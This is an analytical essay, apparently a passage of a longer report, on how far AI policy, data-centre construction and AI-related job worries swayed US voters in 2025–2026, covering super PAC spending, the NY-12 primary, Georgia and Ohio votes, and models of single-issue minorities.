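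AI is an awkward issue for an established party. Republican leaders who follow Trump on it could annoy voters who distrust AI companies, and Democratic leaders also have donors in Silicon Valley. An ambitious outsider has less to lose by taking it up. In "Issue Entrepreneurship and Multiparty Competition" (2015), Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries call a party an issue entrepreneur if it takes up a neglected issue and adopts a position well away from the mainstream. Their main case is European integration, which the big parties of left and right mostly supported and preferred not to argue about. They found that parties doing badly in the existing competition were more likely to take up the issue, because they might do better in a fight over something new than in another fight over taxes.

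The theory comes from countries with many parties. In the United States, where two parties win nearly every election, a politician with a new issue usually has to work inside one of them, most often by running in a primary, where a party chooses its candidate.

A neglected issue can also help a candidate win over the other party's supporters. Many partisans disagree with their own party on something they care about. D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields find in *The Persuadable Voter* (2008) that these people are more likely than other partisans to defect, particularly when a campaign draws attention to the disagreement. An issue that a campaign uses this way is called a wedge issue.

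Suppose that a Republican leads a Democrat by 55% to 45%, and that a fifth of the Republican's supporters, or 11% of the electorate, care about AI and dislike his position on it. If the Democrat talks about AI until one in four of them switches, 2.75% of the electorate changes sides and the Republican's lead falls from 10 points to 4.5. The Democrat will also lose some of her own voters if they dislike her position, so the tactic helps her only if AI divides his supporters more than hers.

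Both theories mainly explain why politicians raise an issue. A candidate who is going to lose on the economy may reasonably campaign on AI even if it has only a small chance of working. The number of candidates who campaigned on AI in 2026 is therefore evidence of how they hoped voters would respond. Evidence of whether voters did so has to come from the races themselves.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

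The closest thing to an election about AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary is almost certain to go to Congress. A primary also removes the biggest obstacle to issue voting. All the candidates belong to the same party, so the voter's attachment to a candidate's party, *p* in the formula, is the same for each of them and cancels out. An issue with a small weight can then decide a vote that it would not decide in the November general election.

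Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, co-wrote New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill that the legislature passed applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. It required them to publish their security protocols, report serious safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and make sure that their AI systems did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of economic losses above $1 billion.

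This made Bores a target for Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The network's first ad against Bores, in December 2025, accused him of handing AI to "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation, eliminate jobs in New York and fail to keep people safe. By February the network had switched to an ad about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations (Wright, 2026, *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*). ICE's operations in the city had caused an outcry on the left. Bores replied that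 he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract, and that people who had profited from the contract were now paying for the ads. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers.

The people who paid for these ads cared about AI regulation, but they evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about ICE. They may have concluded that AI mattered too little to voters to hurt Bores, or they may equally have feared that it mattered a lot and that talking about his AI law would help him. The choice of ad doesn't show which explanation is right.

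Published accounts of the spending don't quite agree.

| Account | Against Bores | For Bores | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million | $23 million |
| Stan | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23.1 million |
| Sledge | not given | not given | $21.3 million |

The second row comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the third from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which used federal campaign finance records. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First, so most of the gap is probably in the figure for Public First. The higher number may include costs that don't appear in federal records as spending for or against a candidate. All of these totals are very large for one primary, and Sledge's is 42% of the $50.7 million that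 the two networks spent on all primaries.

Bores finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit describes Bores's defeat as perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted strict rules had little reason to prefer either man, and the result is weak evidence that voters don't reward a record on the issue. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including his past work for Jerry Nadler, the congressman whose retirement opened the seat.

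Spending doesn't neatly explain the result either. Of the two AI networks, the one that supported Bores spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. The ads may have lost him the nomination, or they may have made a little-known assemblyman famous, in which case he might have done worse without them. The final count doesn't show which, because it doesn't show how people would have voted if the ads had never run.

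### What the super PACs' records show

The two networks' records in November look like a scorecard for the issue.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | stricter regulation | light federal regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates it supported | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The figures are from NDTV Profit, which got Public First's spending from the group itself. Two of Leading the Future's races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, were still undecided at that count, so its final record is between 41 and 43 wins. Stan quotes a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch. That total covers only 68 House and Senate seats, whereas Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. The rest of the difference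 probably comes from what each source counts as election spending.

Taken literally, the percentages would mean that light regulation was the more popular cause. They mean nothing of the kind, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates were going to win anyway. A useful measure would be the number of wins beyond what one would have expected without the group's help:

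effect = actual wins − expected wins without the group

Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 25% chance. These probabilities are invented, but they are reasonable for a list of mostly safe seats. The expected number of wins is 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2, so 41 wins would not show that the group had any effect. Suppose also that each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance. The expected number is then 8.5, and ten wins would beat it by 1.5. But 17 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 31% of the time, so that result could easily be luck.

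In *Election results*, White tracked super PAC money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. In the primaries for 88 seats, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of the money went to the winning side. The industries' losses were concentrated in expensive races, such as the primary that Bores lost. A count of seats gives that race the same weight as one in which a group spent a small amount supporting a certain winner.

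A win for one of these candidates isn't necessarily a win for the network's policy, either. Many candidates Leading the Future supported had hardly any record on AI. One of its top beneficiaries, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, whom it helped in Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Its ads also often avoided the subject. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a Trump conservative who would promote American technology investment, but never mentioned AI directly. A vote for Gober from someone who saw this ad is weak evidence of support for light regulation of AI.

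The networks also spent little on close contests, which leaves few to study. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The observers he interviewed thought the companies had realized how unpopular they were. The threat of such spending may change what politicians do, whether or not the spending changes votes.

### South Carolina and the swing against the president

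Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive November race. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate, while NDTV Profit puts the sum at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". South Carolina is heavily Republican, and the result was one of the biggest surprises of the year.

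This race is the best single case for the claim that AI decided an election. An unpopular industry backed a candidate, her opponent attacked her for being too close to it, and she lost in a place where Republicans normally win. But Republicans were losing in many such places.

In mid-October, the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll of 2,028 people had Democrats ahead by 54% to 42% among likely voters for Congress. It found that 34% approved of Trump's performance and 62% disapproved. In 2024 he had won the national popular vote by about 1.5 points and South Carolina by about 18. The Democrats' 12-point lead was therefore a swing of about 13.5 points from 2024, and the same swing in South Carolina would have reduced the Republican lead there to between 4 and 5 points.

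By this rough estimate, the national mood accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between Trump's result and a tie. The remaining few points could be due to AI and data centres, the candidates, or a larger swing in Republican states than elsewhere. A pre-election poll is also a poor substitute for the national vote. Even so, the calculation shows that a shocking result could occur with little or no effect from AI.

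Comparing the Republicans supported by the two networks is a simple way to check whether party or AI policy mattered more in the close races. Leading the Future wanted Republicans who were friendly to the industry, while Public First wanted Republicans who would regulate it. If voters were choosing on AI, the Republicans who favoured regulation should have done clearly better. According to Stan, *Fortune* tallied the closest races and found that most Republicans supported by either network lost. That is roughly what one would expect if people were voting against the president's party, although the comparison involves few races and the candidates differed in other ways.

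Turnout may have added to the swing. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 39% of Democrats had thought a lot about the election, compared with 22% of Republicans. At a similar stage in 2022, Republicans had been slightly more engaged. A party whose supporters are more eager to vote can gain several points without changing anyone's mind about AI or any other issue.

### What voters said their votes were about

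Voters' own accounts of their choices also support the national explanation. In the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll, two in five said their vote would mostly be a statement against Trump and his agenda, and one in five said it would be a statement of support. Only 20% said it would be about specific issues and candidates in their district, and that group would include people voting on any local concern, not just AI. When asked to name the country's most important problems, 39% put prices and inflation first, and 63% put them in their top three.

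Some of the votes against Trump could still have been partly about AI. In Navigator's October survey, 52% disapproved of his handling of AI and 33% approved.

However, these numbers give little sign that AI was hurting Trump. His approval on AI was almost identical to his overall approval of 34% in the Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll, and his disapproval on AI was ten points lower than his overall disapproval. The two pollsters used different samples, so small gaps mean little. But if AI had been unusually damaging for Trump, his ratings on it should have been worse than his overall ratings. It seems more likely that many people who knew little about his AI policy answered based on their general opinion of him, and others said they didn't know.

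This weakens the claim that AI was an important part of the vote against Trump. It doesn't rule out an effect on a small number of people, or in places where a candidate's ties to the industry became a local controversy.

### How one could isolate the effect of AI

The ideal test would compare the 2026 election with an identical one in which nobody had raised AI. Researchers can't do this, but some study designs come reasonably close.

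One is a field experiment of the kind that Kalla and Broockman pooled. A campaign would randomly choose some precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, and send their voters ads about the candidates' positions on AI. It would send nothing to the other precincts. Researchers could then compare the official results without asking anyone how they voted. Because the precincts are chosen at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their opinion of Trump. A third group should get ads on another subject, such as prices, so that researchers can tell whether an effect comes from the AI message or just from hearing about the candidate.

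Such experiments have to be large. If researchers interviewed individuals instead of using precinct results, and about half of them supported each party, they would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect. Both networks could afford this. But a super PAC trying to win has little desire to leave half of its voters alone as a comparison group, and if it does run a test, it has good reason to keep the results from its opponents.

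A panel survey like those Lenz used would be cheaper, with the first interviews in 2025, before the candidates had said much about AI. If AI changed votes, people who wanted stricter AI rules should have moved towards candidates who promised them, but only in districts where the candidates differed on those rules. Districts where both candidates took the same position would be the control group.

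For South Carolina, the election returns alone might be enough. The state also elected a governor on 3 November, so the same people, in the same national mood, could vote for or against a second Republican. A researcher could compare Graham's share with that of the Republican candidate for governor in each county. If she ran behind him by the same amount everywhere, she was probably a weaker candidate. But if she ran three points behind in most counties and five points behind in those where companies planned data centres, the extra two points would be a reasonable estimate of the share of the vote she lost there because of the issue. This assumes that those counties didn't differ from the rest in some other way that hurt her in particular.

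Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for the 2026 midterms. The South Carolina comparison would be the easiest to start with, since it needs only the official results for two races and a list of planned data centres.

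## The case that people vote on data centres, bills and jobs

One view of AI in elections is that hardly anyone votes on artificial intelligence as such, but people do vote on a data centre near their home, a higher electricity bill or a lost job. On this view, AI's effect on elections is worth looking for only where people can see what AI is changing, for example by comparing counties that expect data centres with counties that don't.

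### Why a building is easier to vote on than a risk

R. Douglas Arnold's book *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains when voters can hold a politician responsible for a policy. They have to notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and know what the politician contributed. If any of these steps is missing, the politician is fairly safe from blame.

A year before the midterms, commissioners in Piqua, a small city in western Ohio, approved a $1 billion data centre that a developer is building for Meta, the owner of Facebook, on 600 acres of city land. According to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), they used an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. Residents can see the site for themselves and look up who voted for it. On 3 November 2026, voters removed three commissioners before their terms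 ended, with at least 70% voting to remove each one. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had opposed the project, attributed the results to the treatment of residents who came to speak, which he called horrible.

Suppose that an AI system released in California helps criminals shut down Piqua's hospital in 2029. Residents would notice, but the people who decided to release the system don't stand for election, and Congress would have contributed only by not passing a law. Residents who wanted to punish someone would have several hundred members of Congress to blame, none of whom had voted on the question.

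Local projects also threaten the value of people's homes. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), William Fischel argues that homeowners watch local government unusually closely because most of their wealth is in one house, and they can't buy insurance against a bad neighbour. A data centre therefore matters a lot to how a homeowner living next to it votes, even if she never thinks about AI.

### Georgia's electricity regulators

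Georgia voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices and oversees Georgia Power and the state's other big utilities. An election for the commission is therefore close to a vote on electricity bills. The election on 4 November 2025 was the first since 2020, because a lawsuit over whether statewide voting discriminated against Black voters had delayed the elections due in between (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

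Two Democrats beat two Republican incumbents, each with about 63% of the vote. The audited count in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025) gives Alicia Johnson 980,471 votes to 582,400 for Tim Echols, and Peter Hubbard 982,158 to 578,475 for Fitz Johnson. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state-level office in Georgia since 2006, according to Amy (2025) of the Associated Press.

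The defeated commissioners had voted for six rate increases in two years. PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners* says that these raised bills by 33%, or about $500 a year for the average household. Hubbard said in a victory statement that voters were tired of subsidizing corporate interests (The Current, *Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson are the two new PSC Commissioners-elect*, 2025).

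Data centres contributed to voters' anger about electricity bills in Georgia in 2025, but probably less than people later remembered. Electricity use in the state was rising after more than a decade of little change, largely because of data centres, and the commission's chairman was assuring Atlanta business leaders that his colleagues would make data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. But much of the increase in bills up to then came from fuel and from two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which had little to do with AI.

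Low turnout makes the result harder to interpret. Newsday (2025) reported that turnout was only 30% of that in the previous year's presidential election. Echols received about 22% as many votes as Donald Trump did in Georgia in 2024, and Alicia Johnson received about 38% as many as Kamala Harris. The Democrats could therefore have won by these margins without winning over any Trump voters. Elections for city offices on the same day probably also helped them, since cities lean Democratic.

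Still, the national mood alone does not easily explain the swing. Trump carried Georgia by about 2 points in 2024, and the Democratic candidates for the commission then won by about 25, a swing of about 27 points. On the same day, Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia, where electricity prices were also an issue, with swings of less than 10 points from 2024. Far more people voted in those two states, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bills counted against the Georgia incumbents.

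### The ballot measures of 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. Bonatesta (2026) classified the measures for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections, in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
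| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
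| Refused to rezone land | 4 | Ohio |
| Refused another kind of permission | 2 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Only 20 of the 40 votes against data centres produced a ban or a pause, and nine had no legal force. Those nine include Illinois's measures, so the vote of nearly 80% in Joliet was advisory. Some of the coverage exaggerated what these votes did. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that voters everywhere except North Dakota had banned data centres or halted all planned ones.

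The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that Ohio accounts for much of the total. It counts 21 measures that passed there, but voters passed 15 restrictions and defeated six proposals that favoured data centres. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial vote shares.

| Kind of measure in Ohio | Share voting for the limit |
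|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | Granville 82%, Trenton 80%, Sunbury 79%, Urbana 77%, Upper Sandusky 77%, Hubbard 76%, Pataskala 74%, Piqua 67%, Defiance 65%, Conneaut 64%, Oregon 61% |
| Conditions on data centres' tax incentives | Perry 87% |
| Advisory question on allowing data centres | Monroeville 87% |
| Agreement with a data-centre developer | Ashville 82% |
| Four rezonings beside a proposed data centre | Wilmington, at least 79% each |
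| Rules for any large development | Monroe Township 60%, Grove City 54.6%, Sprigg 53% |

Cato is right that these 21 events were not independent, because a statewide group, Conserve Ohio, helped more than a dozen communities write their proposals. But opponents of data centres also won 19 of the 20 measures outside Ohio, so leaving Ohio out changes little.

A more serious problem is that towns vote on data centres mainly where residents are already angry about them. In Wilmington, opponents of the rezoning needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that they filed 1,529, equal to nearly half of that turnout, months before the vote, so the landslide that followed was not very surprising.

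But national polls suggest these towns are fairly typical. In a Gallup poll released in May 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed. An August survey for the news site Heatmap put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Support for the 11 bans in Ohio was similar, averaging about 73% of the vote.

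The few exceptions came in places where the data centre was going ahead anyway. In Harwood, North Dakota, 325 people voted against stricter reviews and 105 for them. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that the rules would not have applied to the project already approved there, and that the mayor objected to their cost for a small city and their effect on other businesses. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026).

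### A ballot measure removes the competition

These landslides are strong evidence of opinion but weak evidence of salience, because a ballot measure removes party loyalty and all other issues from the model of the vote. Two people with the same opinion of data centres vote the same way on a ban even if one gives the issue a weight of 0.001 and the other 0.05, and their votes count equally.

Recalls are better evidence of how much the issue matters to voters, since an official also has a record on roads, taxes and policing. In Urbana, Ohio, 73% of voters chose to remove the mayor. Residents of Union, another town in the area, began collecting signatures for recalls after their own leaders approved a data centre, according to K99.1FM's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*. But recalls differ from ordinary elections because the organizers choose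 the subject and voters can remove an official without voting for the other party.

Urbana's voters may also have been willing to pay for their ban. A developer suing the city over an earlier pause on data centres had offered it $50 million, or roughly $4,500 per resident, to settle and allow the project. The city could owe more than $100 million if it loses in court. The ban still passed with 77% of the vote. This is only a hint that the issue mattered to voters, because many may not have known about the offer and it's unclear how the ban affects the lawsuit.

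### When data centres compete with party

In elections between candidates, voters also weigh other issues, and the evidence that they vote on data centres is much weaker. In the CBS News exit poll, large majorities opposed a data centre in their community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. In each state for which CBS published results, most voters in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed. Most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans were opposed too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

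Those Republicans disagree with their party's leader on data centres, but the issue did not matter enough to them to change their vote. The fact that most opponents voted Democratic is not good evidence that the issue won votes, either. When about three-quarters of the country opposes something and Democrats win comfortably, most opponents will have voted Democratic even if nobody considered the issue.

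State figures also offer little support for the idea that people vote on what they can see. In exit polls that asked about AI and data centres together, 55% of Ohio voters called them a crucial or major factor, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, according to Cato. The national figure was 56%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio had more than 200 projects planned or under construction, 21 ballot measures and a Senate campaign about data centres, yet its voters were no more likely than other Americans to say the subject mattered to them. But most Ohioans don't live near a site, so a strong effect in a few towns could easily disappear in the state average.

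The Ohio campaign closely followed Arnold's recipe by giving voters a visible effect, a government action and a politician to hold responsible. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, called the Republican incumbent Jon Husted "the face of data centers". According to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), Brown blamed Husted for attracting projects to the state and securing tax breaks for them. Brown won, as did Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, who CBS says also made data centres a central part of her campaign.

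Both victories can be explained without data centres. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points in 2024 and Texas by nearly 14. Polls found a national swing of 13.5 points to the Democrats, which would have given them a lead of about 2 points in Ohio and left Texas almost tied. Hinojosa needed slightly more than the national swing to win Texas, and the extra votes could have come from data centres or from many other causes.

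Researchers could test whether Brown's attack worked in Ohio by comparing his gains since his losing 2024 campaign in the 18 communities that voted on data centres with his gains in similar towns that had no measure. If 79% of Sunbury voted for a ban but Brown gained no more there than in the next town, people treated data centres and the Senate race as separate questions.

### Jobs

Job losses are highly visible to voters, and the fear of losing a job to technology is growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried in September 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. About 60% of American adults have a job, so these workers are roughly 16% of all adults.

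Many more people are worried about the economy as a whole. In October, half of adults told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in it, including 42% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. The parties differed less on this than on people being unable to find work, which 34% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were very concerned about.

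Worry about jobs across the country may affect elections more than worry about one's own job. "Sociotropic Politics", a 1981 article by Donald Kinder and D. Roderick Kiewiet, found that Americans' votes followed their judgement of the national economy more closely than their own finances. Someone whose job is safe may still vote against the president if she thinks AI is putting other people out of work.

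But job losses have no counterpart to the Piqua commissioners, because private firms usually replace staff with software without asking any official for permission. Residents also can't collect signatures for a ballot measure against dismissals. If AI does cause large job losses, they would probably affect elections through anger about the economy, much as the spread of factory robots seems to have affected some elections without becoming an issue in its own right.

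### Distrust of AI or ordinary land-use politics

The votes on data centres would matter more for AI policy if people were using them to express distrust of AI. There is some evidence that they are. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are opposed to a data centre in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for a national pause on building AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". A city council has no power over how OpenAI trains its models, so the local zoning code may be the only tool available to a resident who distrusts AI and wants to act on it.

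The correlation has other explanations, though. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may come to dislike AI as a result, and someone who distrusts big companies may dislike both data centres and AI.

There is also a limit to how much of the results distrust of AI can explain. In the exit polls that Cato cites, 58% of Ohio voters said that AI would hurt society. If voters in the towns that banned data centres held similar views, at least 15 of the 73 percentage points in favour of a ban came from people who don't think AI is harmful, or about one in five of the ban's supporters. The share would be higher if any voters who think AI is harmful opposed the ban.

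Opponents of data centres mostly cite local concerns. Residents told WVXU about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects quiet, and an organizer in Conneaut said he didn't want any development on viable farmland (WVXU, *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). Angela Huffman, who led the campaign in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI or development in general (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, 2026).

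Kristin Wade helped collect signatures for a January 2027 vote on banning data centres from Coweta County, Georgia. She works in technology and told CBS News (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, 2026) that data centres are necessary, but she objects to the county turning rural conservation land into an industrial site.

Posts on the discussion site Reddit show a similar pattern. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) grouped posts against data centres by theme and found complaints about water and energy, planning decisions, and costs for people nearby. Only 13% fell under political opposition, such as Sanders's call for a pause. But organizers and Reddit users aren't typical voters, and people may choose arguments they expect a zoning board to accept rather than bring up human extinction.

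The bans don't single out AI. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Such a cap restricts a data centre that stores family photographs if it uses enough power, but not a small one that runs AI systems.

But people evidently object to data centres more than to big projects in general, so ordinary land-use politics doesn't fully explain the results either. The Ohio measures that covered any large development received between 53% and 60% of the vote, and the similar one in Harwood received only 24%. Every Ohio measure aimed specifically at data centres or at land for one did better, with 61% to 87%. Part of the difference may come from rural voters who dislike zoning rules, and part from the amount of electricity that data centres use, so the comparison doesn't show how much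 of the objection is to AI.

### How to tell the two apart

A survey experiment could measure quite cheaply how much distrust of AI adds to opposition. Researchers would describe a proposed building to thousands of people, telling a randomly chosen half that it will train AI systems and the other half that it will store hospital and bank records. Its size, power use, water use and tax payments would be the same in both descriptions. If 75% oppose the AI building, distrust of AI adds three points if 72% oppose the other one, or 25 points if only 50% do. A further group could read about a factory that uses as much electricity, to show whether people object to computers at all.

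Election results could also show whether living near a site changes votes for candidates. Suppose that the Republican share fell from 62% to 50% between 2022 and 2026 in precincts within five miles of a proposed data centre, and from 62% to 53% in similar precincts farther away. The extra three-point drop would be the effect of living nearby. Ordinary land-use politics should produce such a gap, while general distrust of AI should affect both groups about equally, because AI is no more dangerous to people who live near a data centre.

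Companies don't choose sites at random, so the best comparison group would be places that a developer seriously considered but rejected. Leah Stokes compared precincts in a similar way to study wind turbines in Ontario, but nobody appears to have done this for data centres yet.

### What the votes authorize

Officials have good reason to read these results as instructions about land, water and electricity, but much less reason to read them as instructions about AI risk. Voters in Trenton banned the building of data centres above 25 megawatts within the city limits. They did not vote on which tests an AI company should run before it releases a system, or on whether anyone should be able to switch that system off. A company that can't build in Trenton can build somewhere else, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

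The votes could still slow AI development if enough places copied them, since AI companies need a great deal of new computing capacity. Conserve Ohio hopes to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to voters in 2027, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium. People who fear losing control of AI might welcome the delay, but it would depend on complaints that the industry can resolve without changing anything about AI. Soon after the election, the industry's trade group Infrastructure for America published a pledge in which developers promise to cover their own power costs and use less water. If they keep that promise and stay off farmland, many people who voted for these bans may have no further objection to data centres, regardless of what the computers are used for.

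## The case that a committed minority matters more than general concern

Most people who voted against data centres in 2026 will probably vote on a different issue next time. A politician may have more to fear from a far smaller group that votes on the same issue at every election. If so, an issue can shape policy without ranking high in any national poll.

Gun control is the usual example. After a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about 90% of Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales. An amendment to require them failed in the Senate the following April. Barack Obama asked, "How can something have 90% support and yet not happen?" He answered that the other 10% stayed focused on guns at election time. The Senate's rules also played a part, since 54 senators voted for the amendment and it needed 60.

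### How a minority can outweigh a majority

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, which a journal published in 2021, built a model around this answer and tested it on Senate votes. In the model, a politician has to vote for or against a bill. Most voters have an opinion on the bill but choose between candidates on other issues, such as the economy. One minority judges her mainly on the bill and wants it to pass, while another judges her on it and wants it to fail. Supporting the bill wins her more votes than it loses if

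*n*ₚ × *α*ₚ > *n*ₐ × *α*ₐ

where *n* is a minority's share of the electorate and *α* is how much the issue weighs in its members' votes, much like *w* in the distance model. The letter p stands for the minority in favour and a for the minority against. The majority does not appear in the formula because the model sets its weight to zero. It could be nine-tenths of the electorate and unanimous, and she would still have no electoral reason to follow it.

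An earlier version, *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018), gives the full model. Politicians in it also have convictions of their own, or a party line to follow, and voters remember recent votes better than old ones. Slightly simplified, a politician votes against her convictions when

*γ* × *χ* × (*n*ₚ*α*ₚ − *n*ₐ*α*ₐ) > *k*

where *χ* is the share of voters who know how she voted, *γ* converts their support into a chance of re-election, and *k* is the chance of re-election she would give up to vote as she prefers.

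A hypothetical senator favours gun control and has to vote on a bill that expands gun rights. Of her voters, 10% are committed to gun rights, with a weight of 4, and 4% are committed to gun control, with a weight of 3. The weighted difference is (0.10 × 4) − (0.04 × 3) = 0.28. If *γ* is 0.5 and only 10% of voters will remember a vote from early in her term, backing the bill then raises her chance of re-election by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.28, or 1.4 percentage points. If half of them will remember a vote from the last two years, backing it then raises her chance by 7 points. If she would give up to 3 points for her convictions, she therefore votes for gun control early in her term and for gun rights near the end.

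With these invented numbers, she changes sides during her term only if gun-rights voters make up between 6% and 18% of the electorate. Below 6%, she can safely support gun control throughout, and above 18%, she supports gun rights from the start.

### Senators close to re-election

Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of them face an election every two years. So whenever the Senate votes on a bill, some members are close to an election and others are years away from one. Bouton and colleagues compared the two groups, and also compared each senator's votes at different points in a term.

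| Issue | Votes cast by individual senators | Change in the last two years of a term | Change when following the same senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats 7.0 to 8.5 points more pro-gun | about 10 points |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans 1.7 to 2.2 points more pro-environment | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Reproductive rights, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | no clear change in either party | no clear change |

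The pattern fits the model. Gun owners' groups are much stronger than gun-control groups, so Democrats have a reason to move toward gun owners' positions. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast only one pro-gun vote in the data, in 2008, when he was up for re-election. Environmental groups have many members, while few people vote solely to oppose environmental rules, so Republicans have a reason to move toward environmentalists' positions. Abortion has committed voters on both sides, who roughly cancel each other out.

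The effect on Democrats' gun votes also depended on the size of the minority. Bouton and colleagues used gun magazine subscriptions to measure its size, and found a clear effect only in states with a moderate number of subscribers.

The gun results are less solid than they appear. Three of the four estimates that compare different senators are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats showed no significant change, as the model predicts, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change as large as everyone else's.

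An approaching election also has a small effect compared with party. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun, a gap five or six times as large. If 17 of 50 Democratic senators were near re-election, an effect of 8 points would change one or two votes, and the background-check amendment fell six short. A committed minority probably has more influence than this through senators who always side with it, but the comparison can't measure that.

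### Opinions that an opponent could awaken

In Bouton and colleagues' model, a politician can ignore the majority completely. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* suggests that this would be reckless, because legislators also worry about opinions that people don't hold yet but would form if someone told them what their representative had done. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a summary of the book by graduate students, people are more likely to form such opinions when a policy's effects are large, come soon, and fall on people who live near each other, and when someone is available to complain publicly.

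Suppose a senator votes in 2027 against making AI companies test their systems before release, and hardly anyone notices. A year later an untested system shuts down the banks in her state for a week, and her opponent mentions her decision in every advertisement. If she thinks beforehand that there is a 5% chance of this and that she would lose 4% of the vote as a result, her expected loss is 0.2% of the vote. That could be more than she would gain from the AI companies' supporters, so she may vote for testing even though no one tells pollsters that they vote on the issue.

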